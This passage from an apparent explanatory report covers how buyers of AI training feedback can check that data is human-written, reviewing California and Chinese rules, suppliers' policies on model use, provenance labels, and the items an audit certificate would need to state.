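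California's AB 2013 has required generative AI developers to publish documentation of their training data since January 2026 (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*). The law firm Goodwin (2026) examined the statements from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that neither company identifies specific datasets. Both list broad categories, including data from human evaluators and synthetic data. Readers can't tell from these statements whether some of the data attributed to human evaluators was synthetic.

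#### China's 5% rule

China has a pass-or-fail rule with the same 5% limit, but for a different defect. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) requires a company to check a random sample from each data source before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that includes political content, the company may not use the source.

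That kind of rule is far easier to apply than a limit on α, because an inspector can recognise most forbidden content by reading it. If 59 randomly chosen items contain none, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the dataset's items contain any. The audit above needed 10,000 sentences because inspectors can't recognise most model-written justifications by reading them.

The Chinese standards do not require human annotators. The 2025 requirements define annotation as something done "manually or automatically". A draft of the companion standard on annotation, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), explicitly covers preference data and allows automated tools to help. It would void a whole batch of safety annotations if more than 5% of them broke the rules. The final version, the State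 Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and still covers manual and automated annotation.

Two of the Chinese provisions would be useful for certifying human origin. The 2025 requirements bar companies from using commercial training data if the seller can't provide commitments and supporting evidence about the data's source, quality and safety. A buyer could ask for a similar commitment about human origin. The draft annotation standard also requires annotation platforms to record users' operations in detail.

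#### Suppliers' own rules

Companies that sell human feedback differ on what counts as human work. Handshake's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* bans using language models for anything from finding ideas to correcting grammar, unless the company gives written permission. Contributors must keep their notes and drafts for at least 90 days after delivery. If the company believes a contributor used a model, it suspends payment for the work while it investigates, and it may let the contributor provide evidence to the contrary. The policy doesn't set a maximum share of model-written work for a dataset or report a measured share.

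Other suppliers openly combine human and AI work. Appen describes using AI models to annotate data for contributors to review, or to help contributors check their answers before submitting them. isahit uses ChatGPT and other models in some projects to "enhance the annotations provided by our labellers". Buyers may be happy with this, but "human-labelled" doesn't mean the same thing at all three companies.

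The timing of AI help can matter as much as the amount. For the dataset in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two responses, chose one and explained why. The interface showed them an AI-written analysis only after they had submitted all three judgements. This lets the project record each person's first opinion, although it can't stop someone from consulting a chatbot in another window. The project also used a language model to check whether each explanation supported the annotator's choice. That check can catch careless work, but answers would probably pass if a chatbot had supplied both the choice and the explanation.

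#### Provenance labels

General standards for documenting data could include an α estimate, but they don't seem to ask for one. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of companies, has proposed standards that include a field for how a dataset was produced, and CMSWire lists "machine-generated" as one example. OASIS Open's *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance’s Data Provenance Standards* (2025) announced a committee to turn the proposal into formal technical standards. The UK Data Service's *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections* asks creators to put the word "synthetic" in a collection's title and to give the date they generated it. Fields like these depend on the person filling them in knowing the answer, so they don't help much when a dataset is 8% synthetic without its owner's knowledge.

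Cryptography may eventually let a supplier prove the result of an audit without showing anyone the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proposed protocols that certify a dataset's statistical properties this way. A supplier could use one to prove that a marker word appears in 2.1% of the dataset's sentences. Anyone reading that result would still need the reference rates to judge whether 2.1% means that people wrote the data.

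### What a certificate would have to state

An audit of this kind can support a claim about one kind of text, measured against particular references at a particular time, but not the claim that a dataset is "100% human". The table lists what a reader would need to judge the narrower claim, with invented examples.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Sentences in written justifications. The preference labels were not tested. |
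| Kinds of help counted | Drafting and expansion from notes. Proofreading has almost no effect on the estimate. |
| Human reference | 50,000 sentences from 400 supervised raters, recruited from the same countries and working on the same task |
| Machine reference | Four named chatbots with six prompts, including two that ask for casual writing |
| Baseline | 1.9% on separate human text and 6.5% on a mixture with a true α of 5% |
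| Estimate and interval | 1.4% after correction, with a 95% upper limit of 3.2%, from resampling whole raters and both references |
| Slices | English and Spanish passed. Japanese was inconclusive because there was too little text. |
| Date | Feedback from September to November 2026, references from November 2026 |

The auditor should also report the estimate under each plausible machine reference and how many times the supplier submitted data before passing. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* similarly recommends, for its own kind of audit, documenting where the comparison data came from and testing how the result changes with other plausible comparison groups.

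The date matters because the certificate covers only a finished batch, not feedback the same supplier collects later. If raters had already switched to a newer model that the references didn't include, a later audit of the same text could reach a different result, and the buyer should be able to ask for that audit.
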